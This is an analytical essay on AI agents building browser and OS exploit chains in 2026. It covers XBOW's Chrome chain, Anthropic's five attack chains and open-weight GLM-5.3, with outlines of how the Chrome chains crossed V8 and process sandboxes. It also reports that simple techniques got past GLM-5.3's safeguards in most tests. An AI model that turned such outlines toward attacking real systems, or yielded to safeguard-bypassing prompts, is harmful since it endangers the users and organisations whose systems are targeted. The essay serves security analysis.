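In August 2026, the security company XBOW built a full chain against Chrome in six days, with one researcher directing AI agents that ran on a publicly available model. In October, Anthropic reported that an unreleased model had built another Chrome chain with little human involvement. XBOW explained its staff's role fairly clearly, but Anthropic described its own staff's role in only a few words, which makes its result harder to use as evidence that models no longer need experts.

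### XBOW's six-day Chrome chain

Brendan Dolan-Gavitt built the chain between Sunday 2 August and Friday 7 August with agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The exploit started the calculator on a Windows computer when the user loaded the attacker's web page. Google's engineers reproduced the attack, fixed all three flaws and paid XBOW $250,000, the first full-chain reward under rules Google introduced in April.

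A flaw in V8's compiler let the exploit read and write throughout the memory region that V8's sandbox encloses. To reach memory outside that region, the exploit used a flaw in Chrome's code for animated images. The code relied on something V8's sandbox isn't meant to guarantee. This flaw allowed one write to a chosen location, which the exploit used to take over Crashpad, the program that handles Chrome's crashes and runs outside the process sandbox. The chain didn't need a flaw in Windows.

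According to Dolan-Gavitt, XBOW split the work on the exploit into several parallel campaigns: a broad search for flaws, one campaign for each of the three barriers, and another to join the parts. People and agents divided the work as follows.

| Part of the work | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Read Chrome's source code and tested ideas about possible flaws | Chose the targets and supplied background |
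| Checking | Built proofs of concept | Challenged the results and redirected searches |
| Assembly | Developed the exploit stages | Decided which parts to join |

XBOW's plan also reflected considerable expertise. The team prepared alternative routes past the barriers and gave each stage a standard connection to the next, so that it could replace one part without rebuilding the others. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) reported that Google already knew about a bug in one version of the chain. XBOW replaced that bug with another, and the chain still worked.

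This result is unusually good evidence for the third of the four claims that forecasts tend not to distinguish, that AI can build a chain under human direction. The agents attacked Chrome Beta, Google's pre-release test version, with both sandboxes in place and without being given a known flaw. An outside party with no reason to be generous then checked the result. The published tests from the spring had all removed at least one barrier or supplied the flaw.

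The six days followed months of preparation. XBOW set itself the challenge at a staff meeting in January, and its first full Chrome chain took two months. By August, the team had better models, but it also knew much more about Chrome and managing agents. The drop from two months to six days doesn't show how much each contributed. A team new to browsers might need far longer with the same model.

XBOW estimated from its usage logs that the six days cost about $40,000 in AI charges. At $200 an hour, the rate Hacktron used for its researcher in April, one person working day and night for six days would have cost $28,800. The agents therefore cost more than the person directing them, whereas Hacktron's researcher had cost nearly twice as much as the tokens. This change is in line with Sean Heelan's January forecast that attackers would be limited more by their computing budgets than by the number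 of hackers they employ.

The comparison leaves out the preceding months and any help from colleagues. XBOW credits one researcher in its press release, but Dolan-Gavitt writes in his article that "XBOW researchers" chose targets and redirected searches. Even so, the effort was small compared with the two to three person-years he said a chain takes without language models.

Some of the press described the work as autonomous. The Russian headline of Antipov (2026), *ИИ XBOW самостоятельно собрал цепочку взлома Chrome и Windows*, means that XBOW's AI assembled the chain by itself, but he acknowledges in his last paragraph that the research doesn't prove the AI worked without people. XBOW's own publicity could be misread the same way. In the release carried by Taiwan's Central News Agency, the company called the reward the first of its kind for an automated attack platform, while its chief executive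 credited human intelligence and decades of security experience as well as the model.

Similar confusion had arisen in 2025, when XBOW announced that an "autonomous penetration tester" had reached the top of HackerOne's US ranking. A LessWrong post, *be skeptical of milestone announcements by young ai startups*, pointed out that the ranking measured reputation, which depends on how many reports a user files and how many the companies accept. XBOW's account had earned less than $40,000 in total. The Chrome reward is much stronger evidence of skill, because Google paid it for one difficult result. But Google checked that the exploit worked and had no need to check how much of it a person had designed.

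### Anthropic's five attack chains

On 27 October 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* described five "attack chains" the company had built over several months with an internal research model. The chains differ greatly in what they give an attacker, and only the Chrome attack is a full chain as browser researchers use the term.

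| Target | What the attacker gains | What the attack requires | Is it a full chain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome on a Mac | Runs code outside the browser's sandbox | One visit to a web page | Yes, with the same end point as XBOW's |
| Safari | Reads data from sites where the victim is signed in | One visit to a web page | No, because the attacker gets data but not control of the device |
| Android | Copies photos and other data from a locked phone | The phone itself and a USB connection | No, because it bypasses the lock screen without a remote takeover |
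| Windows server | Crashes the server repeatedly | A server that answers HTTP/3 web requests | No, because the attacker cannot run code |
| Linux server | Gains full control over the network | A server that accepts multipath TCP connections | Full control, but the attacker reaches the kernel directly |

A buyer might rank them differently. The Android attack would suit a police force that has seized a phone. Casey Ellis expected such customers to buy unlocking tools instead of full chains. The Linux attack needs no action by the victim and gives more control than the Chrome chain.

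The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026) and TECH+'s *Anthropicの未公開AI、複数の脆弱性を組み合わせた攻撃コードを開発* (2026) both reported that the model joined four flaws in the Chrome chain. One flaw corrupted memory in V8, and another let the exploit escape V8's sandbox and take over the renderer. A timing flaw then revealed the memory layout of the more privileged browser process. The last flaw, in Chrome's sign-in feature, let the exploit run code outside Chrome's sandbox. Some coverage gives a much larger number, 62, which is how many Chrome flaws Anthropic reported and Google had fixed by version 156, released on 20 October.

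Thirteen of those 62 flaws were sandbox escapes. An attacker with all thirteen could have replaced one that stopped working, whereas Louis Nyffenegger had expected in the spring that losing a single link would break a chain. But Google could fix all thirteen once it had the reports.

Anthropic wrote that the chains took only "initial prompting" and "little human involvement". In April, its staff had "worked with" Mythos Preview to add a sandbox escape and a privilege escalation to a browser exploit. Taken at face value, the new wording means that a model now did alone what had recently taken a joint effort. But The Hacker News noted that Anthropic didn't say what people did at each step of each chain. "Initial prompting" could mean a single sentence or a long brief naming promising parts of Chrome, and a person could still have chosen the best of many attempts. Anthropic's phrase "little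 to no user interaction" refers to the victims, not to how much staff steered the model.

Outsiders can check some of the claims. Google and Apple credited Anthropic and Claude for particular fixes, and Google's release notes list an Anthropic researcher "assisted by Claude". The public record lists no finder for the Windows flaw, and The Hacker News found no public record of the Android fix. Microsoft had patched the Windows flaw in April and Apple had fixed the Safari flaws in June, so those two attacks are weak evidence of progress since the summer. The Chrome and Linux fixes date from October.

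In one of its clearest failures, Mythos Preview could not exploit any of the network-reachable Linux kernel flaws it had found in April, which Carlini and colleagues attributed to the kernel's layered defences. The newer model's Linux attack got past those defences at least once, on servers using one optional networking feature. This doesn't show that the newer model could have exploited the earlier flaws, because Anthropic may have come across a more useful one.

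### Breaking into company networks

Britain's AI Security Institute tests a different skill by having models try to break into simulated company networks. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network, which had no active defenders.

A model could be excellent at taking over networks and still fail to build an exploit chain for Chrome. A company has many machines, accounts and programs, and an intruder can succeed through any weak combination of them, including a careless setting or a password left in a file. An attacker starting from a web page has fewer options. They must get past V8's sandbox and then the process sandbox, in code that Google's engineers and thousands of outside researchers constantly search for bugs.

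The lack of defenders in the institute's test matters because, as Heelan argued in January, a single mistake in a live network may reveal the operation. Mythos Preview could act conspicuously in the test without anyone removing it from the network, so we can infer little from the result about how it would perform against a company whose security staff respond.

Real intruders were already using agents. Anthropic's *threat intelligence report september 2026* (2026) described a way of running autonomous attacks that had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. Anthropic had first documented it in a suspected state campaign in November 2025. Anyone could download similar scaffolds, such as PentAGI. Anthropic forecast that more attackers, from individuals to organised groups, would adopt these methods. The forecast has no date or number, so it would be hard to prove wrong.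 It also concerns the stages of a break-in, few of which need a new exploit.

### How close open-weight models came

In late summer, the Chinese company Zhipu AI released GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported for Anthropic on 29 September, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that the model could build end-to-end exploits on its own. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had already judged it the strongest open-weight model for cyber work.

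Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reported that GLM-5.3 produced exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), a difference small enough to be explained by chance. Thomas Ptacek had given open-weight models until the end of December to match the capabilities he described in March, and by this measure GLM-5.3 did so early.

However, "end-to-end exploit" is a looser term than "full chain". Anthropic uses it for what Mythos Preview could do in April, when most of that model's exploits crossed only one barrier. A similar score on such tests doesn't mean that GLM-5.3 could get from a web page to running code outside Chrome's sandbox. Anthropic also competes with Zhipu AI and gains if governments regard unrestricted models as dangerous. The American assessment is useful partly because it came from a body with no commercial interest.

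In *To the Frontier and Back Again*, a September talk and later article, John McIntosh (2026), a security researcher with more than 15 years' experience, described finding two zero-days in a Windows service with Claude Opus 4.8. The service runs with high privileges, so an attacker could use such flaws to escalate privileges, which might be one stage of a chain. He then gave open-weight models the same task. A GLM model found a flaw unaided, most of the others needed a little help, and most built a working proof of concept.

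McIntosh already knew that the flaws existed when he ran the second hunt, so he could recognise a real flaw immediately and tell when a model needed guidance. Someone searching unfamiliar software would not have that advantage. His results still suggest that a criminal or an exploit company could do part of this work on private machines. That would weaken Nyffenegger's argument that exploit companies must fall behind because they can't reveal their targets to an AI provider. McIntosh added that the local models needed "a lot less convincing" than the commercial ones, whose guardrails had hindered him.

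Other tests of finding flaws suggest the same. Hacktron's *Security research & insights* summarises a comparison on 15 real flaws in an open-source web application, in which the best commercial models still led but open-weight models were catching up fast. APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, published *finding zero days with any model* (2026), in which a researcher who built workflows on his own framework, IronCurtain, argued that the ability to find zero-days lies in both the model and the software that manages it. He reported reproducing some of Mythos Preview's well-known discoveries with ordinary commercial models.

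His argument is plausible for discovery but less convincing for chains, because Lee and Brumley had given every model in their V8 test the same kind of help, and only the strongest regularly escaped V8's sandbox. Reproducing a famous discovery is also easier than making it, since the researcher knows that the flaw is there. A December experiment casts some doubt on the value of elaborate scaffolds even for discovery. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using models to find logic bugs, which break a program's unwritten rules without causing a crash or other failure that automatic tools detect, and found that the simplest methods worked best.

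By 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. According to Blanco, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open-weight models. It is fair evidence against an immediate catastrophe, but a month is a short time, victims seldom learn which model helped an attacker, and a spy with a working exploit would try to keep it secret. Lambert's point also fits Michał Zalewski's view that attackers were never short of exploits.

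### Reactions from practitioners

Dolan-Gavitt wrote that the speed of the August work was "challenging even for us", although his company sells tools for this kind of work. Hacktron, which in April had recorded how often Opus 4.6 went off track, took the strongest position in an account titled "Exploit Development as We Know It Is Dead". The account describes how Hacktron later had GPT-5.6 Sol, at two settings, and Grok 4.5 try to write a Chrome exploit. Only the higher Sol setting, Sol Ultra, produced what Hacktron called a complete chain, in a test that used about 2.1 billion tokens.

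That headline is more a judgment about a trade than a forecast, and it is hard to test. The token count is close to the 2.3 billion that Hacktron's researcher used with Opus 4.6 to attack Discord's copy of Chrome, so it is not obvious that the newer model searched more efficiently. The "chain" in that earlier work did not have to escape a process sandbox. The failure of the other two entrants also shows that success depended heavily on using the best model at its most expensive setting.

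McIntosh was enthusiastic about finding flaws but cautious about the steps after that. He compared the situation to shaking a tree in the garden until zero-days fall out, and wrote that he did not know how long it would last. By his own figures, the first confirmed flaw came 76 minutes after his first request. Setting up tools took about an hour of that, and the agents needed only 13 minutes to read the reconstructed code. At that point he had confirmed a bug but had not built an exploit, and he wrote that the work still required "some human".

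Other people had also found both of his flaws and the bug that XBOW had to replace. Three cases are too few to establish a rate, but they are what one would expect if many researchers use similar models to search the same software. If such collisions become common, parts of a chain will be reported sooner, and its owner will need to keep rebuilding it.

Vulnerability reports were multiplying. McIntosh cited a talk by David Weston of Microsoft, who showed the company's caseload doubling roughly every six weeks. At that pace the caseload would grow about 400-fold in a year, so the trend can't last long. Microsoft's September update fixed almost a thousand flaws, nearly ten times the monthly number earlier in the year.

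Several experts concluded that defenders were now limited more by how fast they could repair flaws than by how fast they could find them. Todd reported this view in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* in October, when Anthropic merged Project Glasswing with another programme and began offering its security models in three tiers of access. This doubt about defence gives no reason to think that attackers will struggle to build chains, and slow repairs would leave them more flaws to use.

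None of these practitioners gave a date by which a model would build a browser chain from one prompt. After July, the people closest to the work mostly described what they had just seen.

### Whether directing is still the bottleneck

Over the year, people arguably moved from doing the work to directing it. In April, according to VPNCentral, an expert had to guide, verify and repair Opus's work at nearly every stage of the Discord attack. In August, XBOW's agents wrote the stages while people chose targets and questioned results. In October, by Anthropic's account, people did little after the first prompt. Mathias Payer had described the whole job as "promptable" in the spring, and each case came closer to that than the one before.

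The three cases make a trend plausible, but their models, targets and teams are too different to measure one. The last case also rests on a company's description of its own unreleased product.

The other reading is that directing the work was always the scarce skill. Mark Dowd argued in April that experts would gain most from AI because they know where to look and can dismiss bad ideas quickly. XBOW's team spent their six days deciding where to look and which ideas to drop. They had also decided beforehand to split the problem by barrier and to prepare spare parts. Without that preparation, they might have lost the reward because of the known bug. All the published chains against current browsers came from teams with long experience in exploitation.

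But experts are also the people most likely to try, and no one has published a comparable attempt by novices, so the presence of experts in every successful project doesn't show that the projects needed them. A useful experiment would give the same agents and budget to people who have never attacked a browser, and record how often they had to step in and whether they knew what to tell the agents. XBOW could supply the expert half of the comparison by using its agents' logs, from which it reconstructed the cost, to count how often its researchers changed the course of the work.

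The work can also require an expert without that expert limiting how many chains get built. A researcher who repeated XBOW's run all year without a break would produce about 60 chains, more than the fifty Chrome exploits that Dowd thought it absurd for an agency to stockpile. For an intelligence agency that already employs such researchers, expert direction is no longer much of a constraint, and reliability, upkeep and the supply of undiscovered flaws matter more. A criminal gang without a browser expert would still be unable to build chains, unless it could obtain a model that needs as little help as Anthropic says its own did.
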